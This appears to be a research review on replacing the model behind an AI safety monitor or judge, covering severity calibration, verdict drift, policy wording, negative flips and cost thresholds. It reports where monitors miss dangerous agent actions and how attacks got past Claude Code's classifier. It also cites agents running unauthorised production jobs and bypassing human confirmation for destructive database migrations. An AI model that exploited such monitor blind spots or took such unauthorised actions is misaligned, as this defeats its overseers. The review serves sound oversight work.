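Zhang and Yang propose about 200 judge calls on anchors before a new judge scores anything important. The team makes three checks in order:

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors lie less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the team should not use the new judge.
2. If the rankings of the two versions agree less well than repeated rankings by either version alone, the team should rescore old cases or keep the old judge.
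3. If more than 10% of decisions at the acceptance threshold differ, the team should recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang set these limits by convention, after seeing most of their data, and then applied the first and third checks to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs without changing the limits. Neither new judge had lost resolution. Decisions differed on 12.5% of the anchors for GPT and 16.7% for DeepSeek, so both needed recalibration under the audit's rules. On 220 proposals from the pool, the old and new GPT judges' decisions differed on 32.7% before recalibration and 19.1% after it. They did not repeat the DeepSeek comparison on the pool.

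The second check is so strict that it may not help a team choose. Zhang and Yang report repeat runs for four swaps, and all four fail it, including the Qwen swap that they treat mainly as a shifted scale. A team that followed the list literally would never reach the recalibration step. The anchors can also give a wrong estimate of the shift, which was too high for Gemma and too low for GPT. About 24 anchors were enough for a stable result with the healthy open-weight judges, provided the anchors included both sound and flawed proposals.

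A team that only wants to know whether a judge has changed needs very few cases. In Sunkavalli's study, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest shift took about 100 essays. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a judge repeatedly rescored a fixed set of human-labeled items while also scoring new material. Since the items and labels never change, a growing gap between scores and labels must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs, so it could reveal an unannounced update by a provider.

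Detecting a change is much easier than deciding whether it is acceptable in a monitor. In the invented example, Successor A changes 0.5% of verdicts and Successor B 3.0%, both far below the audit's 10% limit. The log contains few dangerous actions, so an operator might build an anchor set in which half the actions are dangerous. At the same error rates, A would change about 5.6% of verdicts on that set and B about 5.4%. Both would pass the third check with almost the same result, although on the full log A misses 18 more dangerous actions than the incumbent and B misses 14 fewer. A team that replaces a monitor's model should expect verdicts to change in both directions and compare the changed ones with reference labels, even when the average score has hardly changed.

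## How far candidate monitor models differ in what they call dangerous

Candidate models may all notice the same violation and still disagree about how serious it is. The most direct evidence is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had 16 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score the same 2,904 coding-agent sessions.

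### Sixteen models on the same sessions

Apollo Research had an AI editing agent insert failures into real coding sessions. The failures were exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, deletions the user had not authorised, and a broader group of safety and security problems. Each candidate read the whole session and scored it from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to the organisation). The candidate was told which type of failure to look for, but not what the editing agent had inserted or where.

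The reference scores came from a longer process, in which several models that could see the inserted failure scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the scores. Apollo's staff adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 sessions they checked by hand. Models still produced the reference scores, so a candidate scores well by agreeing with other models, and a bias they all share would not show up. Apollo calls this circularity its most important caveat.

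Claude Opus 4.8 came closest to the reference order of severity, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Claude Sonnet 5 was close behind at 40% of the cost. But a threshold applies to the scores themselves, and a model can rank sessions well while scoring them all too low. With extended reasoning off, Opus 4.8 differed from the reference by an average of 1.00 points and Sonnet 5 by 0.96, which is enough to change the verdict on cases near the threshold.

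The errors also followed patterns. Claude models often identified a violation correctly but then heavily discounted its severity, particularly if the work looked local or internal, or if the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted severity the least, though their average scores were still at or below the reference. GPT-5.4 Nano inferred worst-case scenarios from routine actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score violations as production incidents whatever the context, while Gemini 3.5 Flash often scored how well the agent had completed its task. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes let an action pass because nobody had explicitly forbidden it, as when an agent bypassed human confirmation for a destructive database migration.

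Some models scored minor failures too high and serious ones too low, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct their scores.

A candidate's settings also matter, mostly for small models. Extended reasoning raised the rank correlation of small models by 0.06 to 0.09 but barely changed it for the largest ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.69 without extended reasoning. If an operator tests a small successor with extended reasoning and then turns it off to save money, the deployed monitor will be noticeably worse than the one that passed the test.

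### One threshold, opposite verdicts

Apollo describes two sessions on which the models disagreed widely. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran the full production pipeline. The run incurred API fees and changed production data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, correctly noting that tokens of this type are publicly visible by design.

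**Severity scores for two sessions, from 1 to 10**

| | Unauthorised production run | Public website token |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Reference** | **8** | **2** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose the incumbent monitor runs on GPT-5.5 with a threshold of 7 and flags the production run. If the operator switches to Opus 4.8 and keeps the threshold, the same run scores 5 and the monitor no longer flags it. Opus 4.8 detected the violation and described the run as a material failure of a production system, but scored it lower because the damage was recoverable.

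If the threshold were lowered to 5, the monitor would flag the production run and clear the harmless token, so on these two sessions it would do better than the incumbent, which flags both. No threshold would separate the two sessions for Sonnet 4.6, which scored both 2. It detected that the agent had exceeded its task in the production run, but gave a low score because the fix was correct, the pipeline finished without errors and the system was internal. GPT-5.5 has the same problem, since it scored both sessions 7.

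Apollo picked these sessions to illustrate the differences, so they aren't evidence of how often a swap would reverse a verdict. They do show that two very different candidates can lose the same catch. In the invented example, Successor A loses 20 catches. The operator would need A's scores for those actions to tell whether they fell just below the threshold or near the bottom of the scale, and so whether a new threshold is worth trying.

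### Models from one company share their errors

Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the reference. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.93, while the highest between any model and the reference was 0.90. Apollo also compared the models' errors, meaning the gap between each score and the reference score. These errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern.

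An operator who moved from Opus 4.8 to Sonnet 5 would therefore probably see high raw agreement, partly because both models misjudge the same sessions in the same direction. Moving to a GPT model would change more verdicts, and some of those changes would correct old errors. The correlations could also mean that the reference is wrong where the two Claude models agree against it, which only people reading those sessions could determine.

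Averaging the scores of models from different companies gave better results than any single model. Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 reached a rank correlation of 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. These figures are somewhat inflated because Apollo chose the best combinations on the same sessions it used to measure them. Averaging repeated runs of one model helped much less, since this reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent leniency.

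Averaging several models' scores also reduces the effect of replacing one of them. If a successor to one of three models scores a case three points lower, the average falls by only one point. But the combination of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs about $0.89 per session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone and $0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash, the cheap model Apollo recommends.

### The same policy in different words

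A monitor's written policy may have been revised many times, with each revision tested only on the incumbent model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives reasons to doubt that such a policy will work equally well with another model. In the study, four small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) used the same policy to judge whether the same records of agent behaviour were safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with Claude Haiku on 88% of the records but with Gemini on only 63%. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous records, so agreement on ordinary traffic would probably be higher.

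They then reworded the policy, for example by using synonyms or moving exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. After the researchers subtracted the rate of change on identical reruns, the share of verdicts that changed with rewording ranged from 1.1% for GPT-5.4 mini to 7.6% for Gemini. Moving the exceptions alone changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. In one case, an agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku called this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from".

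The judges also changed their verdicts on mostly different records. In every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on fewer than one in five of the records where at least one did. So if an operator has adjusted the wording until the incumbent handles its difficult cases correctly, the successor may fail on cases that caused no trouble before. The study concludes that accuracy alone does not justify replacing one judge with another.

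A larger model may be less sensitive to rewording. For GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt, which changed 6.3%. Sol is the only large model in the study, so the study can't show whether size is the reason. Results from one policy don't carry over to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive of the four small models to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one, at 6.1%. An operator therefore has to test candidates with the policy the monitor will use.

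### Judges that keep their own definition of danger

Operators also need the successor to follow the policy where the policy differs from common ideas of safety. For example, a security company may allow its agents to attack the company's own test servers, which most models would treat as dangerous.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested how well an unusual policy is followed by 13 judges, three of them built specifically for safety classification. The main test used 779 user requests in Arabic, French, Japanese and Korean. Professional annotators had labelled the requests in enough detail for the researchers to work out the correct verdict under several policies. One altered policy treated all information about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even in a neutral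 request for help.

The new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% of them on average. Removing the policy made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard definition. So a judge can score well on an ordinary safety benchmark without following the written policy, because the policy matches what the model learned in training.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the definitions but removed every reference to safety, asking the judges to sort requests into categories A and B. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies, though still fewer than they should have. So the judges could apply the new definitions, but references to safety seem to have made them use their own instead. An operator with an unusual policy could try neutral labels, but would need to test the new wording separately.

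The judges differed in how closely they followed the altered policies. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Responsiveness did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so an operator who chose the more accurate of two candidates could get the one that is less responsive to the policy.

These results seem to conflict with *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, which found that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one flipped 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 71% of DeepSeek's, almost all from unsafe to safe. But the two studies used different judges, cases and policies, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Some of the flips may also have been wrong. The lenient policy flipped 30% to 68% of the verdicts on records that human annotators had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards. The annotators' standards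 may not have matched the two policies exactly, so some of those flips could be legitimate. Still, a change of policy may alter judges' verdicts too much as well as too little.

The most informative test cases for a monitor are those where the operator's policy differs from common ideas of safety. If the successor correctly judges attacks on the company's own test servers, it is probably following the policy. Correctly flagging an upload of stolen passwords doesn't show this, since almost any model would do so without instructions.

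### How the choice of judge affects other decisions

Companies also use judges to decide whether a new version of a chatbot or agent is safe enough to release, so changing the judge can change those decisions. Han, Jung and Lee measured this effect in *SURE* (ICML 2026). In the SURE procedure for reviewing updates, the old and new versions answer the same fixed set of safety prompts, a judge chosen in advance labels the answers, and a statistical test compares the two versions prompt by prompt. The result is a decision to release the update, block it, or escalate it for further review.

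SURE compares the versions prompt by prompt because an update can raise the overall safety score while bringing back failures that the older version had avoided. It also produces a short record of the result, including how many prompts the versions differed on, the assumptions behind the choice of judge, and how the judge compared with human labels.

Han, Jung and Lee applied the procedure to 10 pairs of old and new models, each with 12 different judges. The test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Depending on the update, between 0 and 11 of the 12 judges blocked it, so a company could have avoided any of these blocks by choosing a different judge. The rejections must involve at least six of the ten updates, since none had more than 11. The choice of statistical test mattered far less than the choice of judge, as alternative tests agreed with the standard one in 95 of 96 comparisons.

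Five people then labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed closely, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.823. Comparing the judges' verdicts with these labels showed that some judges were stable but uninformative. A judge that called every answer safe, like the monitor that never flags anything, would be an extreme example.

This study varied the models under review, not the judges. But a company that replaces its monitor's model may likewise approve an agent it would have rejected under the old monitor.

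### Changes to monitors already in use

No company appears to have published a comparison of a deployed safety monitor before and after its model was replaced. The closest public account is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which discusses the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code. Apollo Research attacked the classifier and shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

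The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would have caught about 60 of those and missed about 18 that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The update lost some earlier catches even though its developers were trying to catch more attacks and succeeded overall. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the two versions, so we don't know whether the new one wrongly interrupts work more often.

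The same article reports a different kind of replacement, in which the classifier took over from human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each one a dangerous command during a coding session. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, while the classifier blocked 937, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only 6 that they had rejected. The classifier and the testers agreed on just 23% of the commands, yet the classifier was far better at blocking dangerous ones. The experiment included no harmless commands, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

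Outsiders often can't tell which model a monitor runs on. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (March 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's documentation named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier's model. In July, Apollo recommended against using Sonnet 4.6 as a single judge because other models were better or cheaper. Apollo's instructions were different from the classifier's, so this doesn't show that the classifier was weak. Anthropic's August article doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell whether it had changed by then.

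OpenAI has published launch figures for Auto-review, which rules on requests by its coding agent Codex to act outside a restricted environment. On internal traffic from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of these requests. OpenAI tested Auto-review's ability to stop dangerous actions partly on synthetic cases, because real traffic contained too few of them. By August, Anthropic was warning that its comparison with Auto-review might be out of date, because OpenAI had released a new version the week before.

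*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 companies that develop or host models. None published enough for an outsider to connect a safety evaluation with the exact system users were getting. So an operator who builds a monitor on one of these services can't rely on a published evaluation to describe the successor, and has to run both models on their own cases.

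## The rule that a dangerous verdict is never loosened

Once both monitors have run on the same cases, an operator can require the successor to flag everything the incumbent flagged as dangerous. Only loosened verdicts violate this rule, whereas raw agreement counts loosened and tightened verdicts alike. How well the rule works depends on how the operator defines "dangerous" and how consistent the monitors' verdicts are.

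### From software tests to negative flips

Software engineers have long used a similar rule. They call it a regression when something that worked before an update fails after it. To prevent regressions, they keep a suite of tests, each with a fixed expected result, and run the suite after every change. If a test fails, they hold back the new version until they have dealt with the fault. After fixing a bug, they usually add a test for it so that it can't return unnoticed.

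Developers now test AI agents in the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without such tests discover problems only after release, when fixing one failure creates others. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* recommends that the team responsible for an incident write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. Under this guide, a change to an agent's configuration that lowers the pass rate isn't automatically rejected, but someone reviews it before it goes in.

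*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent system that can propose changes to its own policy. Developers write the tests for a feature before the feature itself, and every change must pass the entire suite, which grew from 122 tests to 563. The system may make its policy stricter without approval, but only a person can approve a change that loosens it.

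Machine-learning models are harder to test this way, because retraining can change the answer to any case. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers they started training from. Both were right on 78.3% of images, but they gave different answers on 10.4%. Yan and colleagues call a case a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. They measure how common this is with a simple ratio:

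negative flip rate = negative flips / all cases

Even a large gain in accuracy doesn't prevent negative flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, 3% of images still flipped from right to wrong.

Language models have the same problem. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, fine-tuned successive versions of Llama, Vicuna and Phi for the same tasks and found negative flips even when the fine-tuning procedure stayed the same. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which answers would flip. The flips were not just the cases where the old model had been unsure, and no single warning sign worked best across tasks and updates. An operator therefore can't save effort by comparing two monitors only on cases where the old one was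 unsure.

Malware detectors can also miss things they used to catch after an update, as Claude Code's classifier did. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated detectors in stages as new apps appeared. After an update, a detector missed as much as 3% to 6% of the malware it had previously caught.

For a safety monitor, the negative flip rate has the same weakness as raw agreement, because it mixes lost catches with new false alarms. In the invented example, Successor A has 28 negative flips (20 lost catches and 8 new false alarms), and Successor B has 225 (1 lost catch and 224 new false alarms). Their rates are 0.28% and 2.25%, which makes A look eight times better. On dangerous actions alone, A loses 20 of the incumbent's 170 catches (11.8%), while B loses 1 (0.6%). Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model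 got right instead of by all cases, so an operator who reads a published rate has to check which denominator it uses.

### Training a model to flip less

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues propose focal distillation, which penalises the new model when its output departs from the old model's, with an extra penalty on examples that the old model got right. In one test it cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged, at about 30%. Ghiani and colleagues added the same method to their malware detectors and reduced regressions by up to half. Echterhoff and colleagues gave the new language model a small add-on, trained to follow the old model where the new one was wrong, and reduced regressions by up to 40%.

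*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the new image classifier must also learn categories the old one didn't know. The training method preserves the margin by which the old categories outscore competing ones. It lowered the negative flip rate from 14.0% to 9.3% on one dataset and from 9.2% to 6.0% on another.

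None of these methods reached a negative flip rate of zero. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model would achieve this but improve nothing. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues first required the rate to be zero or below a fixed limit, but had to soften this requirement into one term of the training objective, traded off against accuracy.

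Most operators of safety monitors can't use these methods, because they rent the successor from a provider and don't control its training. They can only adjust its instructions and threshold or choose another model.

### Four versions of the rule

People who say that a dangerous verdict must never be loosened may mean any of four things:

| Version of the rule | What breaks it | Successor A | Successor B |
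|---|---|---|---|
| No cleared flags | Any loosened verdict | Fails (40) | Fails (61) |
| No lost catches | A loosened verdict on a dangerous case | Fails (20) | Fails (1) |
| No severe lost catches | A loosened verdict on a severe case | Depends on the 20 cases | Depends on the 1 case |
| No fall in sensitivity | A smaller share of dangerous cases caught | Fails (85% to 76%) | Passes (85% to 92%) |

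A ban on clearing any of the incumbent's flags is the easiest version of the rule to apply, because it needs no reference labels, but it also gives the most misleading result. B breaks the ban 61 times and A 40 times, yet 60 of B's 61 cleared flags were false alarms, compared with 20 of A's 40. A perfect monitor would break it 196 times, once for each of the incumbent's false alarms.

Banning lost catches removes this distortion and requires few labels. Every lost catch is a loosened verdict, so someone has to judge only the 40 loosened verdicts for A and the 61 for B, rather than all 10,000 cases. B now looks far better than A, but it still fails because it loses one catch, which the 15 dangerous actions it newly catches don't offset.

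If the ban covers only severe cases, the operator has to decide beforehand which harms are severe. Uploading customers' passwords to a public website might count, while restarting a test server without authorisation might not. Suppose 17 of the incumbent's 170 catches were severe. If losses fell on the catches at random, A would have about an 11% chance of keeping all 17 and B a 90% chance. But real losses are rarely random. A model that misses one password theft may well miss others like it, so the operator has to look at the individual cases.

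The requirement that sensitivity not fall differs from this rule because it allows gains to offset losses. Ghiani and colleagues give the net decline in accuracy as the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, where a positive flip is an old error that the new model corrects. On the dangerous actions in the example, A has a net decline of 20 − 2 = 18 catches, while B's is 1 − 15 = −14, a gain of 14 catches. To calculate this, someone also has to label the tightened verdicts, 10 for A and 239 for B.

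A successor that lost 30 catches and gained 30 others would pass this test too. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 30 lost cases have in common. If all 30 are password thefts, the monitor has developed a blind spot, even though its sensitivity is still 85%.

None of the four versions limits false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would pass all four. An operator who adopts any version therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

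### The case for an absolute rule

An absolute rule is easy to audit, because an outsider needs only the list of cases and the successor's verdicts to check whether the operator followed it. A weighted score is harder to check, because the outsider must also know how the operator chose the weights and whether they changed after the results came in.

The rule is also hard to argue away. People who want the savings from a cheaper successor can usually find a reason to call a particular miss untypical or harmless, but this is harder if the expected verdict was fixed before anyone ran the successor. Soni makes a similar argument for writing tests before features, because a system that proposes its own changes then has to meet a target it didn't set.

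Averages can also hide a change in the worst harms that few people would accept. If a successor catches 15 more unauthorised file deletions but misses a theft of customer data that the incumbent would have stopped, the higher total doesn't make up for the theft to the customers. Detection of known attacks deserves special protection for another reason, which is that an attack caught last year may come back. Ghiani and colleagues make this argument for malware, where a few families dominate for years and attackers reuse old samples or modify them slightly.

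A rule against loosening need not produce more false alarms. In Soni's system, one component adjusted its own detection thresholds in response to feedback but could not loosen them on its own. On three test sets, its miss rate fell from between 50% and 67% to zero, with no false alarms before or after. But a program can check whether a new threshold is stricter than the old one, whereas a new model can loosen some verdicts and tighten others. Successor A loosens 40 and tightens 10, so nobody could class the replacement as a tightening and approve it automatically.

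The requirement that a person approve any loosening does carry over. In the example, someone could read all 61 of B's loosened verdicts in a day or two and would find 60 corrections and one real loss. That is much more useful to know than that B broke the rule 61 times. Under this requirement, a cleared flag prompts a review but doesn't by itself block the successor.

### Monitors that fail their own test

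An ordinary program gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, so a failed regression test points to a real change. A language model may give a different verdict on a second run. If a rerun reverses each catch with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an unchanged monitor keeps all n catches is

(1 − q)^n

With 170 catches and a q of 1%, the incumbent's chance of repeating every catch is 0.99^170, or 18%. It would therefore fail a test against its own earlier verdicts more than four times out of five, losing 1.7 catches on average. Successor B lost only one catch, which may have nothing to do with the new model. Successor A lost 20, far more than this variation would explain.

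Several studies in 2026 measured how often judges reverse their own verdicts, and a rate of 1% is fairly low by comparison. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* has the most relevant figures, because its judges read records of agent behaviour. At temperature 0, two identical runs gave different verdicts on 0.7% of records for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 5.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. An unchanged monitor would keep all 170 catches 30% of the time at a reversal rate of 0.7%, but less than once in 100,000 attempts at 6.8%. The study's many ambiguous records probably raised the reversal rates.

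Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on comparisons of chatbot answers. The judges' versions stayed fixed and the temperature was 0, but the share of reversed verdicts still ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again the steadiest. Ayyagari suspects the cause is the way cloud servers process many requests together, which can change how numbers are rounded, but did not test this.

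Individual verdicts can change a lot while the totals hardly move. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and then repeated the run unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Yorke's outcomes included ties, so they could change in more ways than a monitor's verdict of flag or clear. Still, the result suggests that an operator can measure a monitor's sensitivity much more reliably than its verdict on any one case. A rule against loosening any dangerous verdict depends on every verdict, so this noise affects it most.

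Close calls are the most likely to be reversed. In Yorke's study, a rerun changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a clear winner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one benchmark, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, always where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

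The rule is slightly harder to pass when the flips are concentrated in a few borderline cases. Suppose that 17 of the 170 catches each flip 10% of the time and the other 153 never do. The average is still 1%, but the chance of keeping all 170 is 0.9^17, or 17%, slightly lower than if every catch flipped 1% of the time. However, the problem is easier to solve, because the operator can find the 17 cases by running the monitor several times.

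### Repeat runs and majority verdicts

The usual remedy is to run each monitor several times on every case and take the majority verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses the majority of three runs as a judge's verdict, and six runs gave nearly the same results. In the invented example, taking the majority has a large effect.

**Chance that an unchanged monitor keeps all 170 catches**

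| Verdict taken from | Every catch flips 1% of the time | 17 catches flip 10% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 18% | 17% |
| Majority of 3 runs | 95% | 62% |
| Majority of 5 runs | 99.8% | 86% |
| Majority of 11 runs | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Some cases need many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50. Three runs were enough for the steadier questions, while even 50 were too few for the least steady. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so clear-cut dangerous actions should need fewer runs. But if a monitor flags a case about half the time, no number of runs will produce a stable majority, so the case is unsuitable for a pass-or-fail test.

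Majorities can also hide a real decline. Suppose the incumbent flags a password theft in all 11 runs and the successor flags it in 6 of 11. Both flag it in a majority of runs, so the successor passes. But a deployed monitor normally reads each case once, so the successor would miss this theft almost half the time. The operator should record how many runs flagged each case and compare those counts as well as the majorities.

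Operators might try to make the monitor's verdicts more consistent. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, and dropped several other instructions, the share of outcomes that changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But 41.6% of the outcomes also differed from those under the original instructions, so the changes in effect produced a different judge. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. The most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, was also the most influenced by the order of the answers. Operators can use repeat runs to tell whether a lost catch is a lasting change, but they need the reference label to tell whether the old verdict was right.

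### How the rule makes monitors stricter over time

The ban on clearing flags has another main problem, which repeat runs don't solve. The successor must repeat every flag the incumbent raised, including the mistaken ones, and the model after it must repeat all of the successor's. Because each model can add flags but never remove them, the number of false alarms on a fixed set of cases can only stay the same or grow.

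Suppose the operator applied the rule to Successor B by restoring the 61 flags it had cleared. B would then catch 185 dangerous actions instead of 184, but its false alarms would rise from 360 to 420 because 60 that it had correctly removed would return. If two more replacements each added 224 new false alarms, as B did, and also had to keep all the old ones, the total would reach 868. The false-alarm rate would have risen from 2.0% to 8.9% over three replacements, although nobody had decided to make the monitor that strict.

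A ban on lost catches doesn't preserve known false alarms, but it gives special status to whatever the incumbent happened to catch, including minor violations and borderline cases flagged by luck. It doesn't protect equally dangerous actions that the incumbent missed.

### A short list of must-catch cases

Operators can keep the advantages of an absolute rule by applying it to a short list of cases that every successor must flag. Several people should examine each case and agree that it is dangerous, severe and clear-cut. Because the expected verdict comes from their judgement and not from the incumbent's record, the list excludes old false alarms and can include serious attacks that the incumbent missed. Real incidents are obvious candidates, and Anthropic advises turning each one into a permanent test.

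Before using the list, the operator should run the incumbent on it several times. If the incumbent flags a case in some runs and clears it in others, the case may be less clear-cut than it seemed, or the monitor may have a weakness that needs fixing now. If the successor repeatedly clears one of the remaining cases, it probably differs from the incumbent in a way that matters.

In Soni, each safety rule comes with deliberately broken versions of the system that the automatic checker must reject, because passing a checker that never rejects anything proves nothing. The list of cases for a monitor can be tested the same way, by running it on one dummy monitor that clears everything and another that flags everything. A list of only dangerous cases would reject the first but pass the second. Adding some plainly harmless actions that the monitor must clear, such as a routine clean-up of temporary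 files, would make the list reject both.

The must-catch list can't replace a measurement of overall sensitivity. Ghiani and colleagues note that antivirus signatures, which are fixed patterns that identify known malware, give stable results on malware seen before but fail when an attacker changes it slightly. The list has the same limit, especially if the operator keeps rewording the monitor's instructions until every case on it passes. Even a perfect result on a few dozen cases is weak evidence that the monitor will catch other dangerous actions.

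It must also be possible to remove cases from the list. A company might start to allow its agents to restart production servers, which would no longer be a violation. If nobody may remove that case, every later successor will have to flag permitted work, and the monitor will again grow stricter by default. Soni's requirement for loosening fits here as well, so a named person should approve each removal and record the reason.

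In the invented example, the decision about Successor B would then depend on its one lost catch. If that action belongs on the list and B clears it repeatedly, B can't take over until the operator has fixed the fault, perhaps with clearer instructions, and retested B. If the action was a minor violation, the operator can weigh the lost catch together with B's 15 gained catches and 164 additional false alarms.

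## Setting the price of a miss against a false alarm

To judge whether Successor B's 14 additional catches are worth its 164 additional false alarms, the operator needs to set a cost ratio, c, which is the number of false alarms it considers as bad as one missed dangerous action. If c is 20, the operator would accept up to 20 extra false alarms to catch one more dangerous action.

### From a price to a threshold

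In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) applies such prices to single cases by choosing the verdict with the lower expected cost. Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous. A false alarm costs 1, a miss costs c, and a correct verdict costs nothing.

- Flagging the action is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
- Clearing the action is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c.

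Flagging is cheaper when 1 − p < pc. Adding p to both sides gives 1 < p(1 + c), so the monitor should flag whenever

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, c is 1 and the monitor should flag actions that are more likely dangerous than not. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 20 and the monitor should flag anything with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, so many of its flags will be on actions that are probably harmless. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large transaction that is most likely legitimate.

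Correct flags aren't free, because someone has to review them too. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points, and finds this mistake in a well-known dataset on German bank loans. Its cost table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash is the same either way. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting a reviewer's time on false alarms but not on real dangers. If reviewing any flag costs $5 and a missed action does $5,000 of damage that a catch would prevent, a miss costs $4,995 more than a catch. Dividing that by the $5 cost of a false alarm gives a c of 999, so the monitor should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

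A severity score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean a 70% chance of danger, so the operator can't apply the formula to scores directly. Elkan describes a similar problem with naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding their threshold by experiment. The operator can do the same by trying each threshold on a labelled log and keeping the one with the lowest weighted total of misses and false alarms.

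### Total cost in the example

The total cost of a monitor's errors on a log is

total cost = c × misses + false alarms

For the invented log, this is 30c + 196 for the incumbent, 48c + 184 for Successor A, and 16c + 360 for Successor B.

| Cost ratio c | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B | Cheapest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 | 211 | 208 | 368 | A |
| 1 | 226 | 232 | 376 | Incumbent |
| 10 | 496 | 664 | 520 | Incumbent |
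| 20 | 796 | 1,144 | 680 | B |
| 100 | 3,196 | 4,984 | 1,960 | B |

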